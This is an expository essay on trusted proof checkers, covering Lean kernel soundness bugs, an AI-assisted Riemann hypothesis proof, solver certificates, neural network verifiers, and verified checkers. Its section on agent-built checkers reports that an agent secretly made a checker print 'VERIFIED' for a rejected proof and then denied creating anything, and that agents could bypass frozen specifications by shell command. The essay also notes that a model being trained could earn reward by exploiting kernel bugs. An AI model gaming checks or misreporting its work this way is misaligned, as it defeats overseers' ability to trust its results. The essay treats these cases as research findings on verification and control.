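| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Stored results of equality tests depended on the order of the tests | Yes, nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | The kernel gave a wrong answer to "is this a proposition?" | Not nanoda; probably Lean4Lean |
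| 4.33.1 | A counter in Lean's runtime software could overflow | Yes, any kernel that doesn't use that software |

Patrick Hulin found the undeclared-variable bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. Faults that survive the export are more serious, because comparator can't remove them. Lean's developers marked these faults in the notes for version 4.33.0 (2026).

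Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported the three August faults that 4.33.1 fixed. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results in groups. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it concluded that a equals c, even where a direct test would have failed. That conclusion is mathematically correct, but the same comparison could give different answers depending on what the kernel had tested earlier, and other parts of the kernel relied on consistent answers. An OpenAI agent built two separate exploits from this inconsistency.

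The fault that nanoda shared involved Lean's rule that all proofs of the same statement count as equal. For example, "there is a digit" can be proved by giving 0 or by giving 1. Lean treats these as the same proof, so it must not let anyone read the digit back out, because that would make 0 equal to 1. Before allowing such a step, the kernel tests whether it has a proof of a proposition. When it couldn't finish this test, it returned "no" instead of reporting an error, so the safeguard did not apply. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The developers believe that Lean4Lean, another independent checker, did not have this fault.

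The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory while Lean programs run, so a person could have read every line of the kernel's logic without finding it. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could push the count past its maximum, so that it wrapped round and the runtime freed an object still in use. The attacker could then use this to prove False.

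All three faults need deliberately constructed input, according to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), so they matter to people who check untrusted proofs but not to people who compile only their own work. Lean's developers also added defensive checks, including one that verifies the rules the kernel generates for each inductive type.

Other proof assistants had similar problems. People using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found seven proofs of False in Rocq (formerly Coq), a system whose logic resembles Lean's.

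### A false proof outside the kernel

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a short false proof that relies on a faulty function for extracting part of a string. The proof looks like another kernel failure, but the kernel was not at fault. If a program asks for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The researchers used this mismatch to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

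The proof used *native_decide*, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts its answer as an axiom. The tactic is fast, but it adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. The extra axiom appears in the list of axioms the theorem depends on, so anyone who followed Lean's advice for checking proofs would notice it. The researchers came across the mismatch while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

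### When a second kernel helps

A false proof gets past a group of kernels only if every one of them accepts it, so adding a kernel helps to the extent that its faults differ from the others'. Wheeler used the same reasoning in his compiler test. Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs, and their finding applies to kernels too.

The failures of Lean's kernels have overlapped for several reasons. Lean4Lean, which was written in Lean so that its developers could prove theorems about the checker itself, inherited the phantom-parameter bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. A false proof based on the faulty proposition test passed nanoda, even though nanoda is a separate implementation. In the Collatz case, the two kernels had unrelated bugs, but a single proof exploited both. Independent kernels therefore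 protect well against honest mistakes, but less well against someone looking for a false proof that all of them will accept.

An AI system in training may exploit bugs in Lean's kernel. If a developer rewards a model for every proof the kernel accepts, the model earns the same reward for exploiting a bug as for finding a real proof.

Developers can test their checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website with a collection of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. Declining a proof because it uses unsupported features doesn't count as an error. In late November 2026 the arena had 36 entries, counting variants, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel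 took about 34 minutes of computing time to check Mathlib, nanoda took 16, and the fastest entry took just over one.

One of the invalid proofs uses a nested type with an unused parameter, as the Collatz proof did, and only one of the 36 entries still accepted it. Lean4Lean accepted no invalid proofs but rejected several valid ones, which is inconvenient but doesn't make its acceptances less reliable. Someone writing a new kernel can use the Arena to find known kinds of mistake quickly. The Arena can't test for kinds that nobody has thought of, so a kernel with a perfect score may still have faults.

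### Three responses to the summer's bugs

De Moura argues that the Collatz bug was a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He says that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs, but that people have to keep both up to date. "This is going to keep happening," he wrote in a comment that Brossard quotes, because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. Later events support him only in part. Nanoda stopped most of the exploits, but three weeks after the postmortem, the developers disclosed the faulty proposition test, which had let a single false proof pass both programs.

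Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, that Lean's kernel does too much. He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. In Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel translates an inductive definition into simpler ones and proves the properties it needs, so a mistake in that code makes the definition fail. Lean's kernel generates the rules for inductive types itself, and a mistake there can produce a false theorem.

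The faults support Paulson's argument fairly well. The phantom parameters and the clashing names both involved nested inductive types, and the attack on the equality test used the rules that the kernel generates. Lean's logic does not require the kernel to handle nested types. The previous version, Lean 3, translated them into simpler types outside the kernel, although this made them slower and more awkward to use. A smaller kernel would not, however, have prevented the overflow in the runtime.

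Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to the whole enterprise. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, of which Lean had checked 162. They contend that the volume of machine-written proofs guarantees that most flaws will go undetected, and that one false lemma in a shared library could invalidate everything built on it. Citing Thompson, they also ask who checks the checker, and they point to the summer's bugs as evidence that the problem is real.

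Some of their argument rests on a misreading of the design. They write that a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the reasoning of the model that wrote it, but the model is outside the trusted computing base. They attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the postmortem describes two unrelated bugs. A false lemma is a real danger, but stored proofs make the damage easier to repair because people can recheck the whole library with a fixed kernel and find out which theorems fail.

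DeMillo and Lipton's point about volume is stronger for theorem statements. A kernel can check a million proofs without anyone reading them, but a person has to read each theorem and its definitions to see whether they express the original problem. This work grows with the number of results. DeMillo and Lipton report that mathematicians spent days on it with OpenAI's manuscripts.

### Seventeen million lines

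On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis using the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. If true, it puts the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Alpöge also claimed to have proved a generalised version for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions.

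Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. The Collatz "disproof" four months earlier had relied on a kernel exploit, so mathematicians had good reason to ask whether the archive contained another.

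A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They started from the statement, which was already in Mathlib and is short enough for a person to read. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Number theorists and Lean experts had vetted this definition. Dozens of people compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels then accepted the export, including con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs of their own soundness.

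Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled and passed Lean's kernel, the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model was involved in both the proof and the check. He published the scripts so others can repeat the check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the archive through nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three, as Head Topics (2026) reported in Japanese.

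Maier noted on the morning of 22 November that the official kernel had accepted every file separately but had not finished checking the full export, although the communities' statement listed it among the kernels that had. Volunteers also tested whether the theorem's formal statement had the intended meaning. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, an upper limit on the sum of a number's divisors. The volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof of that equivalence, and the result passed a full comparator run. A subtly wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have made this combination fail.

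The proof soon became much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 300,000 lines, written to be readable, and another of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein and Sutherland found no errors in their checks. The shorter proof leaves less room for a hidden exploit, but 76,000 lines is still a lot to read. The article also says Alpöge was joking when he described a written version of more than 250,000 pages.

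Human understanding is further behind. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. By 1 December, when Root.cz published *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, others had produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with a lot of help from AI. No humans had completed a full independent review, and nobody had substantiated a serious error. The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one essential arithmetic bound unproved.

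Soon after the announcement, the mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent" in a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He added that people have to be careful that a Lean check proves what they want it to prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but before it considers an award, it requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

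## Checking a solver's answer instead of the solver

Mathematicians use Lean to check proofs that a person or an AI system has already found. Engineers more often use a *solver*, a program that answers a logical question by itself. A SAT solver, for example, takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and determines whether they can all hold at once. A security analyst can use these conditions to describe a computer network and an attacker's route into it. If a route exists, the solver returns the values that describe it, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the conditions. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no combination of values works, the analyst has no values to check. Solvers are large programs tuned for speed, and one with a bug could miss an attack and give the same answer it would give for a secure network. Instead of trusting the solver, the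 analyst can ask it for a certificate.

### Refuting four clauses in two steps

SAT solvers work on *clauses*. A clause lists some options, at least one of which has to hold. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four. A person can confirm this by trying the four combinations, but 300 variables have more than 10⁹⁰ combinations. A solver instead derives new clauses as it searches, and it can write them down as a certificate. Here it needs only two:

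5. x (from clauses 1 and 2)
6. the empty clause (from clauses 5, 3 and 4)

The empty clause has no options, so it can never hold. Deriving it shows that the original clauses conflict.

The checker confirms each step by *unit propagation*, which means that when a clause has only one option left, that option must hold. For step 5, the checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which leaves clause 2 with no options, so x must be true. Step 6 needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 has no options left.

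Modern solvers can produce a certificate like this with little extra work because they already learn such clauses during the search and essentially only need to log them, as *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) explains. The solver stays outside the trusted computing base because, if its conclusion is false, some step in the log fails the check.

The two main formats, DRAT and LRAT, differ in how much work they leave to the checker. A DRAT file lists the new clauses and the old ones the solver has stopped using, but not which clauses justify each step, so the checker has to search for them. LRAT adds their numbers as hints, like the ones in brackets above, so the checker doesn't have to search. Both formats also let a solver add a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, provided it can't make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable. A solver can use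 such a step to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation.

DRAT is easier for solver developers to support, and the SAT competitions had accepted only DRAT since 2014, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021). *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, therefore puts a third program between the solver and a small final checker. This program reads the solver's DRAT file, finds the hints and writes an LRAT file. Nobody has to trust it either, because the final checker checks the LRAT file.

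The largest of the 206 LRAT proofs that Philipp checked takes up 4.6 GB, nearly as much as the export of Lean's whole mathematical library. But a checker can follow a proof's hints quickly. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking an LRAT proof from CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, now takes less time than finding it.

### False claims about neural networks

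A *neural network verifier* tries to prove that no input in a given region changes a network's output. The region might contain every version of a photo in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. If the verifier finds a version that the network classifies differently, it can return that photo as a counterexample. If it reports that none exists, it usually provides no evidence, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. These tools have more than 20,000 lines of code.

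Rounding is one source of false claims by verifiers. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A verifier that ignores rounding can prove a property that holds in exact arithmetic but fails when the network runs. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit this difference systematically. They searched for inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about an existing network, and found a way to build networks that make another kind of verifier give wrong answers.

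Other false claims come from ordinary bugs. At the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in one set of image-recognition tests. These claims later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. No competitor had found a counterexample, so the results gave no sign of the error.

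Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. They trained the networks to misclassify the planted inputs by a narrow margin and to withstand the usual searches for mistakes everywhere else. A verifier that declares one of these networks safe in the region around a planted input must be wrong. With 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, they found bugs in three leading verifiers: Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

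The problem persists. VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, now awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 94 failures for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. These counts combine incorrect answers with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many properties a tool falsely claimed to have proved. The competition also has trouble deciding what counts as a counterexample. Earlier rounds allowed some leeway for rounding, so the judges could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it.

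### Certificates for neural networks

Take a network with one input x and the output y = max(0, x) − x. The function max(0, x), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. Suppose a verifier claims that y can never be −1 or less. It can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x is at least 0, then max(0, x) is x, so y is 0.
- If x is at most 0, then max(0, x) is 0, so x + y = 0. But if y were at most −1, adding the two limits would give x + y ≤ −1, which is a contradiction.

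A larger network may need a split for many of its ReLUs, which produces a tree of cases. In each case, only linear equations and inequalities remain. A theorem called the Farkas lemma guarantees that if these conflict, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, like the sum in the second case above. The certificate contains the tree and the weights. The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds to confirm the contradiction in each case.

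The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shrinks certificates by removing intermediate facts that are unnecessary for the final contradiction. Depending on the benchmark, this cut the average proof size by 37% to 82% and the checking time by 30% to 88%. It increased the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%.

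If rounding leads the verifier to a faulty proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes. This only helps if the checker's own arithmetic is reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that also uses floating-point numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in a proof assistant so that they could prove it correct. Another design, in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), uses exact fractions.

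Verifiers attempt much larger networks than certificates have covered so far. The 2026 competition included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the tests on that classifier change only one pixel. The competition's vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, had only two or three layers. Entrants did not have to supply a certificate when they claimed that a property holds, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one as a longer-term goal.

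Verifiers often simplify a large network before analysing it, which makes certificates harder to produce because they must justify the simplification too. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines a simplified network from the tool CORA with a Marabou proof about that network. *TorchLean* (2026) checks results from outside verifiers such as α,β-CROWN in Lean, so that users need to trust only a small checker.

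Even a perfect certificate may not apply to the network people deploy. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers analyse an idealised network with unlimited precision, while the deployed network rounds its results, and may round them differently on different hardware. An exact checker can confirm the proof about the idealised network, but not that the deployed network behaves the same way.

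### Checkers that no person has read

Writing a verified checker used to require scarce experts. In November 2026 Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, reported that AI agents had built several without anyone reading the code or the proofs. Nearly all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The checkers cover three kinds of solver: SAT solvers; z3, which handles formulas with arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables; and clingo, which works with if-then rules and can report that a solution is the best possible. For each type of certificate, the agents wrote a specification and a slow reference checker in the proof assistant Isabelle, and proved that the checker is sound. In most cases they then wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust. The fast SAT checker matched the speed of the fastest unverified SAT checker.

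The agents verified the Rust checkers with Verus, a tool that turns a program and its specification into questions for z3 and accepts z3's answers without checking them. The checkers' own verification therefore depended on z3's answers being right. To remove this circularity, the agents modified z3 to produce certificates and ran the checkers on every answer that Verus had used to verify the checkers. All 3,726 answers passed, including those for 17 small example programs. Philipp cautions that this result shows the system covers the code it was designed for, but is little evidence about Verus programs in general.

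A person set the goals and reviewed the specifications, which the system then froze so that the agents writing the code couldn't weaken them. Separate agents reviewed everything else and looked for counterexamples. One important specification, for a language that Verus uses internally, failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' validation tool had reported complete success each time. In the fourth, a reviewer found a working attack in which two trusted programs read a specially constructed name differently, causing the system to certify a false claim.

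The trusted *parsers*, which read input files, were another weak point. If a parser misreads a question, the checker can correctly answer a different one. No person read the parsers' code. Philipp relied on comparing separate implementations and on deliberately changing the code to see whether the tests failed. One parser had no second implementation, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of 18 deliberate changes to it. Three of the missed changes could have led the system to accept false claims, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18 changes.

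Philipp also deliberately attacked the system. The SAT checker rejected all five false proofs in the trial, but the software that restricted the agents had six gaps. For example, it blocked an agent from changing a frozen specification with an editing tool, but not with a shell command. In an earlier trial, one agent had altered the function that prints the verdict so that a hidden setting made it print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof. The agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing. After repairs, the system stopped every attack in the trial, though Philipp acknowledges that a new variant might still get through.

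The new checkers exposed soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. The most striking was in drat-trim, a widely used checker for DRAT proofs. It reads numbers with a leading zero as base 8, so −010 becomes −8. Given the clauses "x₈" and "not x₁₀", with the second written as −010, it reads the second as "not x₈" and accepts a one-line proof that the two conflict. A solver called Sundance had a subtler fault. It ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, so it produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. The verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct for the clauses the checker received.

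The trusted part is much smaller than what the agents wrote, but it is still considerable. The agents produced about 87,000 lines of verified Rust and 45,000 lines of Isabelle. The guarantee depends on about 5,100 lines of specifications reviewed by a person and up to 8,500 lines of unreviewed parsers, drivers and output code. It also depends on Isabelle's kernel, several compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust programs. That part of Verus has three known soundness bugs, which Philipp says do no harm here because a checker that doesn't rely on Verus also has to accept each certificate. The software that protects the specifications runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that set out to disable it might succeed.

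The specification for SAT proofs is only 26 lines long, but a person could still miss something in it. It requires that the checker never accept a false proof, but it does not forbid a checker that rejects valid proofs when given a secret signal, or one that leaks its input. Philipp both designed and evaluated the system, and the reviewing agents used the same family of models as the agents they reviewed. Both sets of agents could therefore miss the same errors, as Knight and Leveson found with human programmers. The evidence for the finished checkers is stronger than the evidence for the process, because other people can rerun every proof.

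### From packet filters to AI actions

George Necula and Peter Lee applied certificates to programs themselves in 1996 and called the idea *proof-carrying code*. Their example was a packet filter, a short program that picks out the network traffic an application wants to see. For speed, the operating system runs the filter with full privileges, so a malicious filter could corrupt the whole machine. Under their scheme, the operating system publishes a safety policy, which might allow a filter to use only the packet and a small working area of memory. The filter's author attaches a proof that the machine code obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof once, then runs the filter at full speed. If someone alters the code before the check, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy.

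*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends this approach from programs to AI systems. It requires three components. A *world model* describes how actions affect the system's surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee can be weaker than a complete proof. In the strictest version, an AI system may act only after it provides a proof that a small checker accepts.

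This would be a powerful safeguard if it worked. Nobody would need to understand the AI system or know its motives, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the honesty of its source. Even a deceptive system far more capable than its overseers would have to find an action that passes the check. Its skill would also be useful, because the system would do the hard part, which is finding the proof.

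But the proof depends on a specification and a model of the world. An operating system defines memory addresses exactly, so a specification can list which ones a filter may use. There is no agreed definition of "this advice harms no patient" or "this message misleads no one", and the effects of advice and messages depend on how people react. If the specification or the world model is wrong, an action can have a valid proof and still do damage. A capable system searching for actions that pass the check may also be good at finding such mistakes.

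One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the problem on a small scale. Its network recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which the network classifies using one hidden layer of 128 units. The benchmark's developers generated reworded versions of a question and drew the smallest box around the corresponding points. A verifier can prove that the network recognises every point in the box, but not that the box contains every way of asking the question.

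*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model doesn't have to describe the whole world. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. Where the effects are uncertain, the model can cautiously allow for more outcomes than will really occur, and developers can use several models or specifications together. This is a good answer for narrow uses. Engineers can state much of what they want from a collision-avoidance network in terms of its five inputs. The reply is much weaker for a general assistant, which affects the world mostly through what people do with its answers. A model cautious enough to cover all of those effects would rule out almost everything useful.

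The most concrete work in 2026 avoids the difficulty by proving less. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified the software that carries out an agent's actions and left the AI model out of the proof. They assumed that the model might request any action the software can express, and proved that the software enforces its policy regardless. The AI system doesn't have to deliver any proofs, because this one covers every request. The method works only for rules that the software can enforce using the requested action and its own records, such as a limit on which files an agent may change. It doesn't establish whether a permitted change is a good idea. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework, which they believe is the first of its kind to have such a proof.

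## Proving that the checker is correct

Small checkers can have bugs too, as LEDA's 30-line checker and Lean's kernel both did. A checker is a program, so people can try to prove that it never accepts anything false. Another program then has to check that proof, so people have to trust the second program instead. This helps if the second program is simpler or more people have examined it.

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) divides the job into three parts. The logic must be sound, meaning that its rules lead only to true statements. The checker's source code must follow that logic. The *runtime*, the software that runs the source code, must do so correctly. Davis and Myreen consider the first part perhaps the easiest, because logicians have studied the common logics thoroughly. People usually trust the runtime without proof, although it has far more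 code than the checker. A kernel in the LCF tradition has at most a few thousand lines that matter for soundness, while the source code of the Lisp or OCaml system that runs it is 15 to 50 MB.

### Milawa's eleven levels

Milawa is a proof assistant that Jared Davis built for his doctorate. Its kernel starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in the most basic steps, which makes the proofs very long. Suppose a checker's only rules are that "not A or A" always holds, and that "A or B" and "not A or C" together give "B or C". A proof that turns "A or B" into "B or A" then has to state "not A or A" and apply the second rule with A in place of C. A better checker would accept the swap as one step.

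Milawa's users can replace the checker while the kernel is running. Myreen and Davis, in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, describe three steps:

1. Define a new checker, which usually accepts all the old kinds of proof step and some new ones.
2. Prove, to the satisfaction of the current checker, that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a statement, a proof in basic steps also exists.
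3. Tell the kernel to switch to the new checker.

In the example, the second step is to show that a swap can always be expanded into the two basic steps. Nobody has to carry out the expansion each time, because the proof covers every case. Later proofs, including the proof for the next checker, are therefore shorter and faster to check.

Milawa has eleven levels, counting the original checker as the first. Level 2 adds rules for "and", "or" and "not". Level 10 can replace an expression with an equal one when a condition holds, and level 11 accepts whole tactics as single steps. Lean keeps its tactics outside the kernel, but Milawa's tactics end up inside the checker, which is safe only because the lower levels have checked proofs about them. The user interface stays outside the checker and doesn't need to be trusted. It lets a user skip proofs or add arbitrary axioms, which is safe because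 the kernel checks the finished proof files separately.

The proofs for all the levels took up more than 15,000 files, 8 GB in total. Myreen and Davis stored repeated parts only once, which reduced this to a single 4 GB file with 525 million abbreviations.

They also wrote a Lisp runtime called Jitawa, because an error in an ordinary runtime could undermine every level. Jitawa receives each new checker as a function during the run, so it has to translate functions into machine code as it goes. It also manages memory and reads the huge input file. They used HOL4, another proof assistant in the LCF tradition, to prove that Jitawa's machine code meets a 400-line specification. The machine code was 7,500 lines long in the first version and 8,200 in the 2015 version.

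At first, Davis and Myreen had only an informal argument that Milawa's kernel would behave correctly on Jitawa. By 2015 they had joined all three parts into one HOL4 theorem. It establishes that the 1,700-line kernel, running on Jitawa, can prove only statements that are true in Milawa's logic, no matter how its users replace the checker. The guarantee still depends on HOL4, the formal model of the x86 processor, a 200-line C program that obtains memory from the operating system, the operating system itself and the physical processor.

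### A certificate checker proved down to machine code

Researchers have applied the same approach to the certificates that SAT solvers produce. In 2021 Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen published *cake_lpr*, a checker for LRAT proofs and a more general format. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language with a compiler that its developers proved correct in HOL4. The chain from the definition of "unsatisfiable" to the machine code has four links:

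1. The developers define the checking method in HOL4's logic and prove that it accepts only unsatisfiable sets of clauses.
2. A tool translates the definition into a CakeML program and proves that the program computes the same thing.
3. The compiler's correctness theorem guarantees that the machine code behaves as the CakeML program does, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.
4. HOL4 evaluates the compiler on this particular program, which yields the machine code together with a theorem about it.

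The result is a proof that if the checker's machine code prints the message for a verified "unsatisfiable" answer, the clauses in the input file have no solution. The proof also covers reading the file, so people have to check the definition of the file format but not the parser's code. Philipp's Rust checkers have no such proof for their parsers or for the Rust compiler.

CakeML's developers also used the fourth link on the compiler itself. The compiler is a function in HOL4's logic, so HOL4 can evaluate it on its own source code, producing a compiler binary and a proof that the binary does what the source specifies. Unlike GCC's developers, they don't have to trust an earlier binary of the same compiler. Thompson's attack could still enter through the software that runs HOL4, which came from an ordinary compiler. But it would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about tampered machine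 code, which is much harder than adding a back door to a login program.

Users still have to trust HOL4's kernel and the software beneath it, the model of the processor, and assumptions about how the operating system loads the program and delivers files. An error in the processor model would be serious, because the theorem would then describe a different machine from the one running the program. But all CakeML programs share one model, so engineers can test it against real processors and everyone benefits from a correction.

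### Metamath Zero and Lean4Lean

HOL4 is larger than the checkers it verifies, and some researchers would prefer a checker that doesn't depend on a larger system. Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero for this purpose, with a simple logic and a proof format that allows fast checking. In the 2020 paper introducing it, he reported checking the main Metamath library of mathematics in under 200 milliseconds. He also planned to use Metamath Zero to verify its own verifier, down to the binary file, so that it could serve as a root of trust for more complex systems, but the full proof was not yet complete.

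Carneiro also leads Lean4Lean, which starts from a widely used existing system. *Lean4Lean*, published in 2026, describes a complete Lean checker written in Lean. The checker took 59 minutes to check Mathlib and its dependencies, compared with 45 for the official C++ kernel. It follows that kernel closely enough to have inherited the phantom-parameter bug, and its documentation on Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* page warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". This similarity is partly an advantage for the proofs, since an error found while verifying Lean4Lean is probably in the official kernel too.

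The verification is well advanced but unfinished. In an earlier paper, Carneiro (2025) reported that work on proofs about the kernel's functions had not properly begun. By 2026 he had proved that the four central functions, which work out types, simplify expressions and test equality, follow a formal version of Lean's rules. These proofs assume some properties of the rules that he has not proved. One is that if an expression has two types, Lean's rules count them as equal. Carneiro published a proof of this in 2019 but later found an error in one of its lemmas.

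He had also not yet verified the code for inductive types or the code that adds new definitions and theorems. A kernel can't be used without the latter. The Collatz bug of July 2026 was in the handling of nested inductive types, so the finished part of the verification could not have caught it.

The attempt still exposed a soundness bug that nobody had found by testing. Lean stores data with each expression, including a 20-bit number showing which variables the expression still depends on. Carneiro could not prove that this number was always right, and asked what would happen if it overflowed. Lean's code checked for an overflow, but then printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". He worked out that an expression nested 2²⁴ (about 17 million) levels deep could lead Lean to treat two different things as equal.

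Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash instead. Carneiro's proof still assumes that the stored number is right for every expression. This is strictly false, although the program would crash before reaching an expression whose number is wrong. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so readers have to trust that no later step in the proof depends on the falsehood.

### What a system cannot prove about itself

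Even a finished Lean4Lean could not prove, using only Lean's own axioms and rules, that everything Lean proves is true. The obstacle is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and has rules a program can check.

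To derive the limit on proving soundness, suppose that the system, T, proves "every statement that T proves is true".

1. Apply this to the statement 0 = 1. T then proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
2. T also proves that 0 is not equal to 1.
3. From these, T can conclude that it does not prove 0 = 1.
4. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1, so T has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T must be inconsistent.

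Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is stronger, because it applies to one statement at a time. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. For example, unless T can prove the Collatz conjecture, it cannot prove that any proof of the conjecture in T could be relied on.

A proof of one's own soundness would be poor evidence in any case, because an inconsistent system can supply one too. People get useful results by proving something slightly different:

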